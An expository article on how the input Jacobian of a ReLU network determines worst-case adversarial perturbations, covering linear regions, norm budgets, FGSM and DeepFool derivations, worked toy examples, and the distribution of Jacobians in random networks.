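# How the input Jacobian of a ReLU network shapes adversarial perturbations

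## What are ReLU networks, input Jacobians and adversarial perturbations?

A neural network that classifies images takes a list of pixel values and returns one score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to the pixels to make the answer wrong. The altered image, called an adversarial example, often looks identical to the original. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a network that labels one picture "Panda" but gives a different label to a second picture that looks the same to the human eye. Attackers usually calculate such changes rather than finding them by chance. For networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, the calculation depends largely on one matrix, the input Jacobian.

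### From layers to a single matrix

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of $L$ layers. Write $x$ for the input and set $h_0 = x$. Layer $\ell$ multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix $W_\ell$ and adds a bias vector $b_\ell$:

$$z_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell .$$

Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $h_\ell = \max(0, z_\ell)$, to each entry, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer's output, $f(x) = z_L$, is the vector of scores. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them on labelled examples, and afterwards they stay fixed.

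Each entry of $h_\ell$ is a unit. In the terms of Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), whose survey is *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a unit is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. At any given input, then, the ReLU step does nothing more than keep some entries and delete others. A diagonal matrix $D_\ell$, with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one, does the same job. This matrix is the activation mask. Putting $D_\ell z_\ell$ in place of $\max(0, z_\ell)$ in every layer and multiplying out gives

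$$f(x) = J(x)\,x + a(x), \qquad J(x) = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1 .$$

The vector $a(x)$ collects what the biases contribute:

$$a(x) = b_L + \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots W_{k+1} D_k\, b_k .$$

$J(x)$ is the input Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which score $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. The biases do not appear in the product, but they affect it because they help determine which units are active. The input gradient is the derivative of one number with respect to the input. That number might be the difference between two scores, or the loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. The input gradient is the transposed Jacobian times a vector, and standard software computes it in one backward pass without writing out $J(x)$.

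For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $z = (x_1 - x_2,\; x_1 + x_2 - 4)$, and one output $f = 3h_1 + 2h_2 - 1$. At $x = (2, 1)$, $z = (1, -1)$, so only the first unit is active. The Jacobian is $(3, -3)$ and the offset is $-1$, so the output is $3 \cdot 2 - 3 \cdot 1 - 1 = 2$. At $x = (3, 1.5)$, both units are active, the Jacobian is $(5, -1)$, the offset is $-9$, and the output is $4.5$.

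### Exact inside a region

The identity is exact, not a Taylor approximation, as Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023) note in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* before deriving the distribution of the entries of $J(x)$ in a network with random weights. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a curved function with its tangent, which generally leaves some error however small the step. A ReLU network has no curvature around a typical input, so $J(x)$ gives the exact change in the scores for a step of any size that leaves every unit in its current state.

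A linear region is the set of inputs that share the same masks, and the network applies one matrix and one offset throughout it. The parameters determine the region's shape. Each first-layer unit switches along a flat boundary in input space, while a deeper unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier unit. Together these boundaries divide the space into finitely many convex polytopes, which are flat-sided cells without dents. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) restates this standard theorem.

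A ReLU network can have a great many cells. Huchette and colleagues describe a construction in which $L$ layers of $n$ units each cut even a one-dimensional input into $n^L$ pieces. The cells of real networks are hard to count, but *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) shows an enormous number of them in one small, flat slice of a network's input space. That network has five layers and 4,096 input dimensions, and it tells two breeds of cat apart. How far an attacker can rely on $J(x)$ depends on how many cell boundaries the perturbation crosses and how much the matrix changes at each.

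$J(x)$ can change only when a unit switches on or off. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) shows that when exactly one unit switches, the matrix changes by a rank-one term, which is a column giving the unit's effect on the outputs times a row giving the inputs' effect on the unit. In the toy network, switching on the second unit adds its outgoing weight, 2, times its incoming weights, $(1, 1)$, which changes the matrix from $(3, -3)$ to $(5, -1)$. The output itself does not jump. At $(2.5, 1.5)$, on the boundary between the two regions, both formulas give 2. The derivative generally does not exist exactly on a boundary, but the boundaries have zero volume, so the matrix is well defined at almost every input.

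### Which architectures fit

The derivation works for any weight matrices, and several common network components can be written as one. In a convolutional layer, each unit depends on a small patch of the image and all patches share the same weights, so the weight matrix is mostly zeros with the same few numbers repeated. Average pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their mean, is also linear. Once training is over, batch normalisation rescales values by fixed amounts, so it is linear too, apart from an added constant. Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2022) count all three as linear layers in *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling*. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which changes the factor $D_\ell W_\ell$ in the product for $J(x)$ to $D_\ell W_\ell + I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The network stays piecewise linear.

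Max-pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, which is not a linear operation, but ReLUs can reproduce it exactly. For two values,

$$\max(u, v) = v + \max(0, u - v),$$

and for a larger group one takes the maximum of pairs, then of the winners, and so on. The trick has had practical use. Reluplex, a program that checks properties of ReLU networks, had no support for max-pooling, and *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) supplies a version of this rewriting to get round that. For the Jacobian the picture is simpler still: at a given input, max-pooling acts as a 0–1 matrix that selects the winning entries.

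Networks with smooth activations are not piecewise linear. The slope of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, varies continuously with its input, so no 0–1 mask can describe it and the Jacobian changes with every step. The softmax function, which many classifiers apply at the end to turn scores into probabilities, is not piecewise linear either, but it preserves the order of the scores, so the analysis can use the scores before softmax is applied.

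Attention is a more serious exception. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, use it to mix the elements of a sequence with weights computed from those same elements, so the input affects both the weights and what they mix. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that entries of the Jacobian of standard self-attention can grow without limit. A function with finitely many linear pieces has only finitely many Jacobians, so their entries are bounded. Results about ReLU networks bear on a transformer's ReLU layers, if it has any, but not on the transformer as a whole.

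### Budgets, norms and margins

To say that a perturbation $\delta$ is small, one needs a way to measure it. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size the attacker may use, $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, and the subscript names the norm. Three norms are in common use:

- The $\ell_1$ norm, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$, is the total amount of change, which an attacker can spread over the image or spend on a single pixel.
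- The $\ell_2$ norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- The $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any one pixel, so every pixel may move by up to $\varepsilon$ at once.

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm, so a budget needs to specify one. Changing each of the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$, 2.8 in $\ell_2$ and 78.4 in $\ell_1$. Some authors also scale the budget to the input. For example, Johnson and Rim allow a fixed fraction of $\|x\|_p$.

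The worst-case perturbation is the change within the budget that harms the output most. Whether it flips the answer depends first on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. A classifier with a single output decides by the sign of that output, and its margin is the output's absolute value. To flip the answer, the attacker has to reduce the margin to zero.

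How quickly that can happen depends on the operator norm of the Jacobian, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector:

$$\|J\|_{p \to q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|Jv\|_q .$$

Here $p$ specifies the norm for the input change and $q$ the norm for the output change. When both are 2, the operator norm is the largest singular value of the matrix. When both are infinite, it is the largest sum of absolute values along any row. The toy network at $(2, 1)$ has margin 2 and Jacobian $(3, -3)$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the Jacobian's operator norm is 6, so the attacker needs $\varepsilon = 1/3$ to bring the output to zero. Lowering the first input by $1/3$ and raising the second by $1/3$ does this without switching any unit.

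The operator norm describes how much $f$ can stretch distances within one region, while the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which $f$ can stretch the distance between any two inputs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) define the constant for any pair of input and output norms in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. For a ReLU network, it equals the largest operator norm of the Jacobian over all regions, so it can greatly overstate the sensitivity at a particular input.

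### Attacks and adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in a single step, in the direction given by the sign of the corresponding entry of the input gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and projects the perturbation back into the budget whenever it exceeds it. AutoAttack is a standard package of several attacks, including variants of PGD, that researchers use to measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Adversarial training is a defence that trains the network on perturbed inputs, recomputing the perturbations against the current parameters as training goes on. Johnson and Rim describe its PGD version as the standard against which researchers measure new proposals, and say it requires roughly $K$ times as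 much computation as ordinary training when each perturbation takes $K$ gradient steps.

### Where the idea came from

The study of adversarial perturbations dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier return a chosen wrong label, and they found a barely visible one for every network and image they studied. In their examples for AlexNet, a well-known ReLU network, the changes made the network label photographs of various things "ostrich".

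Random noise was far less effective than calculated changes. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly, while calculated changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Changes calculated for one network also fooled others to some extent. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data and enlarged the changes calculated for one to a standard deviation of 0.1. The other network misclassified 43% of the resulting images, compared with about 3% of images with random noise of that size. Several of the networks in these digit experiments used sigmoid units or had no hidden layer, so adversarial examples are not unique to ReLU networks.

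Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce adversarial examples. The extreme nonlinearity of deep networks had at first seemed the likely cause. Their argument begins with a single linear score $w^\top x$ over $n$ pixels. If every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. The $\ell_\infty$ size of the change is only $\varepsilon$, but its effect grows with the number of pixels, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. The argument extends to ReLU networks because they are designed to behave linearly, which makes them easier to train.

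FGSM came out of this argument, and its success was the main evidence for it. With a budget of 0.25 on digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, one step raised the error rate of a maxout network, another piecewise linear type, to 89.4%. On a photograph of a panda, a budget of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, changed the predicted label. Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted" while proposing another. The 2014 experiments show that linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples in many cases, but not that it causes all of them. In a ReLU network, the weight vector $w$ in the argument corresponds exactly, though only locally, to a row of $J(x)$, or to the difference between two rows when two classes compete.

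## Why does the worst perturbation depend on the weights and the activation masks?

A ReLU network is affine inside each linear region, so an attacker who stays within one region can compute the worst perturbation exactly with a short formula. The perturbation's direction depends on the network only through the rows of $J(x)$, which depend on both the weights and the activation masks.

### The worst direction for one output

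Take a classifier with one output and suppose $f(x) > 0$, so that the attacker wants to lower it. Let $g$ be the single row of $J(x)$. For any perturbation $\delta$ that leaves the masks as they are,

$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) + g \cdot \delta .$$

The attacker therefore needs to make $g \cdot \delta$ as negative as possible while keeping $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Hölder's inequality sets the limit:

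$$|g \cdot \delta| \le \|g\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1 .$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of $\|\cdot\|_p$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, while $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are dual to each other. No perturbation within the budget can lower the output by more than $\varepsilon \|g\|_q$, and one that reaches this limit is

$$\delta^*_i = -\varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_i) \, \frac{|g_i|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}} .$$

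Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived an equivalent formula for the gradient of the loss and worked out the three usual cases:

- Under an $\ell_2$ budget, $\delta^* = -\varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$. Each pixel changes in proportion to its derivative.
- Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $\delta^* = -\varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$. Every pixel with a nonzero derivative moves by the full $\varepsilon$, and the output falls by $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$.
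- Under an $\ell_1$ budget, the whole budget goes to the pixel with the largest $|g_i|$, and the output falls by $\varepsilon \max_i |g_i|$.

The $\ell_\infty$ case is FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote it in terms of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which the attacker wants to raise, so the sign is positive:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. For logistic regression, which has one linear score and no masks, this step is exactly the worst perturbation. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ it raised the error of their logistic model, which told handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%.

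The same calculation gives the distance to the decision boundary. The output reaches zero when $\varepsilon \|g\|_q = |f(x)|$, so the smallest sufficient budget is

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|g\|_q} .$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds its attack on this formula. In the $\ell_2$ case, the attack moves the input by $-f(x)\,g/\|g\|_2^2$, the shortest route to the boundary of the affine function, and repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) proves that if $\varepsilon^*$ is no larger than the distance to the nearest edge of the linear region, it is the true distance to the decision boundary of the whole network, so a single calculation is enough. Otherwise, a mask may change on the way, and the formula gives only an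 estimate. The formula also does not account for the fixed range of pixel values, which can make the real distance larger.

### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs, three hidden units, one output and no biases:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = (1, -1, -2) .$$

At $x = (1, 0.5)$ the hidden units receive $2$, $1.5$ and $-0.5$. The mask is $(1, 1, 0)$ and the output is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. The Jacobian is the first row of $W_1$ minus the second, $(1, 2) - (2, -1) = (-1, 3)$. The three budgets then give:

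| Budget | Dual norm of $J$ | Distance to the decision boundary | Perturbation that reaches it | Distance to the region's edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ | 0.158 | $(0.05, -0.15)$ | 0.354 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 4 | 0.125 | $(0.125, -0.125)$ | 0.25 |
| $\ell_1$ | 3 | 0.167 | $(0, -0.167)$ | 0.5 |

In every row the decision boundary is nearer than the edge, so all three distances are exact. Substituting the point $(1.05, 0.35)$ into the network confirms the first distance, since the first two units both receive $1.75$, the third is still inactive, and the output is zero.

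At $x = (0.2, 1)$ the hidden units receive $2.2$, $-0.6$ and $0.8$. The mask is therefore $(1, 0, 1)$, the output is $2.2 - 1.6 = 0.6$ and the Jacobian is $(1, 2) - 2(-1, 1) = (3, 0)$, so the second input has no local effect on the output. The shortest attack, $(-0.2, 0)$, also reaches the boundary without changing the mask. The two $\ell_2$ attack directions are about 108 degrees apart, although the weights are identical.

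Swapping the two perturbations is worse for the attacker than adding none, because each then moves the input further from the boundary. Adding $(0.05, -0.15)$ at the second input raises the output from $0.6$ to $0.75$, and adding $(-0.2, 0)$ at the first raises it from $0.5$ to $0.7$.

The example also shows how much the choice of norm matters. Measured in $\ell_2$, the sign step at the first input has length $0.177$, 12% longer than the best $\ell_2$ step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report a far larger gap for GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier. Relative to the $\ell_2$ length of the image, the average perturbation was 0.0019 for DeepFool and 0.047 for FGSM. But they used a single $\varepsilon$ for FGSM across the whole dataset, large enough for 90% of the images to be misclassified, so the more resistant images determined the perturbation size for all the others. The comparison is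 therefore weak evidence on whether the sign of the gradient is a good direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) makes the related point that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation.

### Each entry of the Jacobian is a sum over active paths

The numbers $(-1, 3)$ and $(3, 0)$ come from adding up different routes through the same network. A path starts at one input, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at one output. It is active when every unit on it is active. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, write each entry of the Jacobian as a sum over the active paths:

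$$J(x)_{ij} = \sum_{\text{active } (p_1, \ldots, p_{L-1})} (W_L)_{i\,p_{L-1}} \cdots (W_2)_{p_2 p_1} (W_1)_{p_1 j} .$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the unit that the path uses in layer $\ell$, and each term is the product of the weights along one path from input $j$ to output $i$. The formula is ordinary matrix multiplication written out, with the masks deleting some of the terms. In the example each path has only one hidden unit:

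| Hidden unit | Path products from the two inputs | At $(1, 0.5)$ | At $(0.2, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1, 2)$ | active | active |
| 2 | $(-2, 1)$ | active | inactive |
| 3 | $(2, -2)$ | inactive | active |
| Sum over active units | | $(-1, 3)$ | $(3, 0)$ |

The weights determine the middle column, and the masks determine which of its rows to add. Changing a weight can therefore change the attack even when the masks stay the same. For example, if the output weight of the first unit doubles from 1 to 2, the Jacobian at $(1, 0.5)$ becomes $(0, 5)$, and the worst $\ell_2$ direction then points straight down the second axis.

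*Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021) defines a path's value as the product of its weights, and its activity as the product of the 0–1 states of its units. The value depends only on the parameters, while the activity also depends on the input. A weight can therefore affect the direction of the worst perturbation both through the values of the paths that contain it and through the masks of its own layer and later ones.

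In a deeper network, an inactive unit removes every path that runs through it. Alexandr and Montúfar give an example with hidden layers of 2, 2 and 3 units, in which three inactive units leave only 2 of the 12 possible paths between an input and an output. They also show that the rank of the Jacobian cannot exceed the smallest number of active units in any hidden layer. Two layers in the example have only one active unit, so the Jacobian has rank at most one and its rows are all parallel. Every $\ell_2$ attack in that region therefore has to move along the same line, whichever class it targets.

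Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, looked for attacks in the paths themselves by measuring how strongly each connection carries signal at a given input, as the absolute value of the unit's output times the weight. They hypothesized that clean images rely on a few strong connections, while adversarial images also use many that training had barely strengthened. Detectors that used only the barely strengthened connections could tell clean images from adversarial ones, and the best of them beat two established detectors in most of the settings tested. This is good evidence that the signals differ, but it does not show that the weak connections cause the vulnerability. Signal strength is also different from the derivative, since a connection can carry a strong signal on paths whose products nearly cancel in $J(x)$.

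### Several classes

With several classes the attacker has to make some rival class $s$ overtake the current class $c$. Inside a region the gap between their scores is affine, and its gradient is the difference between two Jacobian rows, $J_c - J_s$. This difference takes the place of $g$ in every formula above, so the distance to the nearest decision boundary is

$$\min_{s \neq c} \; \frac{f_c(x) - f_s(x)}{\|J_c(x) - J_s(x)\|_q} .$$

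The distance to the boundary with another class is the score gap divided by the norm of the difference between the two classes' Jacobian rows. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give this rule for linear classifiers, and Croce and colleagues apply it inside a linear region. The nearest boundary therefore need not belong to the class with the second-highest score. Suppose class A trails by 1 and its row difference has norm 1, while class B trails by 5 and its row difference has norm 20. The boundary with A is at distance 1, and the boundary with B is at distance 0.25.

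Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, computed the row difference directly from the weights, after setting the outgoing weights of inactive units to zero. They used it to attack robustness certificates, which guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the network's answer. Computers round numbers, so the stated size can be very slightly too large. By starting from the row difference and searching nearby floating-point values, they broke up to 15% of the certificates for a network that reads handwritten digits. They say standard gradient attacks do not exploit such errors effectively, partly because the violations can be as small as the thirteenth decimal place.

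Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss instead of choosing a rival class. For the usual cross-entropy loss, let $s$ be the vector of softmax probabilities and $e_y$ the vector with a 1 for the correct label and zeros elsewhere. The chain rule gives the form that Lyu and colleagues use:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = J(x)^\top (s - e_y) = \sum_{k \neq y} s_k \, (J_k - J_y)^\top .$$

The second expression follows because the probabilities add up to 1. It writes the loss gradient as a sum of the directions toward the rival classes, each weighted by that class's probability. With two classes the sum has only one term, so following the loss gradient and closing the score gap are the same attack. With more classes they can differ. In the example of A and B, the term for A is almost three times as long as the term for B, so the loss gradient points mostly toward A's boundary, which is the more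 distant one.

The factor $s - e_y$ can also explain what some perturbations look like. Lyu and colleagues computed $\ell_2$ perturbations for handwritten digits and magnified them tenfold. A 2 lost its bottom right corner and looked like a 7, a 3 became an 8, and a 6 became a 5. They suggest that in such cases $s - e_y$ has a large negative entry for the correct class and a large positive entry for a single rival, so the perturbation erases one digit while drawing the other. Their network used sigmoid units, but the formula for the loss gradient is the same. In a ReLU network, only $s$ changes in that formula as the attack moves within a region.

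### The largest change in the outputs

An attacker might instead try to change the whole vector of scores as much as possible, regardless of the label. Within a region, the change is $J(x)\delta$, and its maximum size is $\varepsilon$ times the operator norm of the Jacobian. When the perturbation and the change in scores are both measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, the maximiser is $\pm \varepsilon v_1$, where $v_1$ is the top right singular vector of $J(x)$, the input direction that the matrix stretches most. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) defines the corresponding vector for any pair of norms. Its sign is arbitrary, since $J(x)\delta$ and $-J(x)\delta$ have the same size.

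This problem is much harder than the earlier ones for some pairs of norms. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) lists the common cases. If the attacker cares only about the largest change in any single score, the maximum is $\varepsilon$ times the largest dual norm of any row of the Jacobian. If the budget is $\ell_\infty$ and the output change is measured in $\ell_2$, the problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient algorithm solves it in general.

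The two attacks coincide when the network has a single output, because $v_1$ is then $g/\|g\|_2$ up to sign, but they can be orthogonal when it has several. For example, suppose the Jacobian rows of two classes are $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. The top singular vector is $(1, 0)$, and moving along it raises or lowers both scores equally, so the predicted class never changes. The row difference is $(0, 2)$, which is orthogonal to that vector.

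How close the two directions are depends on the singular vectors. Write $\sigma_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the singular values and the left and right singular vectors of $J(x)$, and let $r = s - e_y$. Then

$$J(x)^\top r = \sum_i \sigma_i \, (u_i \cdot r) \, v_i .$$

The loss gradient lies close to $v_1$ only if the first term dominates, which requires a large $\sigma_1$ and a reasonable overlap between $u_1$ and $r$. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) states the same condition for networks that map one function to another. Roth and colleagues go further, concluding that the dominant singular vector determines the optimal adversarial perturbation. Their proof covers attacks that maximise the size of the output change, so it does not establish this for attacks on the label. But they found that in trained image classifiers the perturbations aligned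 strongly with the leading singular vectors of the last hidden layer's Jacobian, so the directions often overlap in practice.

### Why the weights alone are not enough

An attacker who has the weights but ignores the masks might simply multiply the matrices together. In the worked example this gives $W_2 W_1 = (1, 1)$, the sum over all paths, active or not. Dividing the score gap by the rate at which the gap closes shows how good this direction is. *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives this ratio for general networks with an error term, which vanishes inside a linear region. At $(1, 0.5)$, the unit vector $-(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers the output at a rate of $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the attacker has to move $0.5/1.41 \approx 0.354$ to reach the boundary, more than twice the shortest distance of 0.158. At $(0.2, 1)$, the attacker has to move 0.283 in the same direction, while the shortest distance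 is 0.2.

The unmasked product is therefore a poor guide at the first input and a tolerable one at the second. Johnson and Rim separate the fixed and input-dependent parts for deep networks. In each hidden layer they replace the mask with $I - vv^\top$, where $v$ is a unit vector along the negative entries of $z_\ell$, which removes those entries just as the ReLU does. Multiplying out gives the unmasked product of the weights plus an input-dependent matrix of rank at most $L - 1$. When several units in a layer are inactive, $I - vv^\top$ differs from the mask, so the sum reproduces the network's output at $x$ but is not the Jacobian. Its low-rank term still identifies a small set of input directions that depend on which units are inactive and how negative their entries in $z_\ell$ are.

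On handwritten digits, Johnson and Rim tested whether attacks use those directions. Removing them from the perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%. In that experiment, most but not all of the attack's success depended on directions specific to the input. They used only one simple dataset and don't claim that the result carries over to larger images.

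Evidence also suggests that attack directions at different inputs have much in common. Khrulkov and Oseledets stacked the hidden-layer Jacobians of 64 photographs and computed a single perturbation that strongly changes all 64 hidden representations. With each pixel changed by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels, it altered the predicted label of 60% of 50,000 photographs for the network VGG-19. The best perturbations for two other networks altered 52% and 44%. One shared perturbation could hardly do this if the directions at different inputs were unrelated. The small example also has a shared component, since $-(1, 1)$ lowers the output at both inputs, but it is not the best direction at either.

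The worst perturbation thus depends on both the parameters and the input, written $\delta^*(\theta, x)$, where $\theta$ denotes all the weights and biases. A theory of attacks on networks with random weights therefore cannot treat $\delta$ as a fixed vector and average over the weights, because each new draw of the weights produces a new $\delta^*$. Kumano and colleagues identify this dependence as an obstacle for earlier methods, and they avoid it by using the operator norm of the Jacobian to bound the effect of every allowed perturbation at once.

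## How is the Jacobian of a random ReLU network distributed?

Before training, a network's weights are random, so $J(x)$ is a random matrix too. Its distribution describes how $J(x)$ varies across repeated draws of the weights, with the input $x$ held fixed. This distribution matters for attacks because, inside a linear region, a perturbation's effect on the output depends on the weights only through $J(x)$.

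### The layer-by-layer recursion

Mean field theory, a method from statistical physics, describes a wide random network by averages over the units of a layer. Suppose each layer has $N$ units, the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the biases are Gaussians with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Dividing the weight variance by $N$ keeps the typical size of a weighted sum over $N$ units from depending on $N$.

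Let $\chi_\ell$ be the mean squared derivative of the loss with respect to the output of a unit in layer $\ell$. The older theory links it to the next layer:

$$\chi_\ell = \sigma_w^2 \, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}'(z_{\ell+1})^2\big] \, \chi_{\ell+1} .$$

The derivative of the ReLU is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. On average half the units are active, so the factor in front of $\chi_{\ell+1}$, called the layer gain $\omega$, is $\sigma_w^2/2$. The mean squared gradient stays steady across layers only when $\omega = 1$, which requires $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. Over 100 layers, a gain of 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its starting value, and a gain of 1.1 multiplies it by almost 14,000.

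Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* that, in networks of width 256, the Jacobian's operator norm vanishes exponentially with depth at $\sigma_w^2 = 0.5$, explodes at $\sigma_w^2 = 4$, and grows only slowly at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. The choice of $\sigma_w^2$ also affects training. With $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, their networks could still learn to read handwritten digits at a depth of 100 layers.

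Kumano and colleagues saw two limits in the recursion. First, it connects neighbouring layers, whereas an attack on the outputs depends on the whole network, and it gives a mean square rather than the distribution of $f(x + \delta) - f(x)$. Second, it does not account for a perturbation computed from the weights. It assumes that the weights in the backward pass are drawn independently of those in the forward pass, which is false but works well for ordinary losses.

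### The distribution of the whole matrix

Kumano and colleagues work with a network of $L$ trainable layers of width $N$, each followed by a ReLU. A fixed random matrix $P_{\text{in}}$ carries the $d$ inputs to the first layer, and another, $P_{\text{out}}$, carries the last layer to the $K$ outputs. Their entries are Gaussians with variances $1/d$ and $1/N$. The Jacobian is then

$$J(x) = P_{\text{out}} D_L W_L \cdots D_1 W_1 P_{\text{in}} .$$

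Their Theorem 4.1 says that if $N$ is large enough, then for any input $x$ the entries of $J(x)$ and of the offset $a(x)$ are all independent, and

$$J(x)_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\omega^L}{d}\right), \qquad a(x)_i \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \; \alpha \sigma_b^2 \sum_{k=1}^{L} \omega^{k-1}\right).$$

The gain is $\omega = \alpha\sigma_w^2$ for a plain network and $\omega = 1 + \alpha\sigma_w^2$ for a residual one. The constant $\alpha$ is $1/2$ for the ReLU and $(u^2 + v^2)/2$ for a variant with slope $u$ on positive inputs and $v$ on negative ones.

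For a plain ReLU network with 1,000 inputs and $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, each entry of the Jacobian has a standard deviation of about 0.03 at any depth, and each row has an $\ell_2$ length close to 1. But the offset grows with depth. With $\sigma_b^2 = 0.01$, its standard deviation is 0.22 at 10 layers and 0.71 at 100.

The theorem removes both limits of the recursion. It replaces all the layers with one Gaussian matrix and one Gaussian vector, so a perturbation computed from the weights becomes a function of that matrix. For example, the sign step against a single output changes it by $-\varepsilon \sum_i |J_i|$, where the $J_i$ are independent Gaussians, so there is no need to track how $\delta$ depends on each weight. But the theorem holds only for an input chosen without looking at the weights, so it doesn't cover the Jacobian at $x + \delta$, a point the attacker picks after seeing them.

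### Where the variance comes from

Each factor in the product for $J(x)$ changes the mean square in a simple way. Follow one column of the Jacobian, which records the effect of a single input:

1. The column of $P_{\text{in}}$ for that input has entries with mean square $1/d$.
2. Each weight matrix replaces every entry with a sum of $N$ terms. Each term contributes $\sigma_w^2/N$ times the old mean square, so the matrix multiplies the mean square by $\sigma_w^2$.
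3. Each mask sets half the entries to zero on average, which halves the mean square.
4. $P_{\text{out}}$ adds up $N$ terms weighted by entries of variance $1/N$, which leaves the mean square as it was.

After $L$ layers the result is $(\sigma_w^2/2)^L/d$, or $\omega^L/d$.

The third step needs care because a mask depends on the weights next to it. A unit is active when $w \cdot h + b > 0$, where $w$ holds its incoming weights, $b$ is its bias and $h$ is the vector entering the layer. The column of the Jacobian enters the layer as a different vector, $v$, and the unit's entry is $w \cdot v$ if the unit is active and zero otherwise. Flipping the signs of $w$ and $b$ together turns an active unit into an inactive one but leaves $(w \cdot v)^2$ unchanged, and both versions are equally likely. The mask therefore exactly halves the mean square in a layer of any width.

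In the residual networks that Kumano and colleagues study, each layer multiplies its output by an extra random matrix with mean zero before adding its input, so the cross terms between input and output average to zero. The input contributes 1 to the gain and the output contributes $\alpha\sigma_w^2$, so the gain always exceeds 1. With $\sigma_w^2 = 0.01$, the variance of the Jacobian's entries grows by 5% over 10 layers and 65% over 100, but with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ it doubles at every layer.

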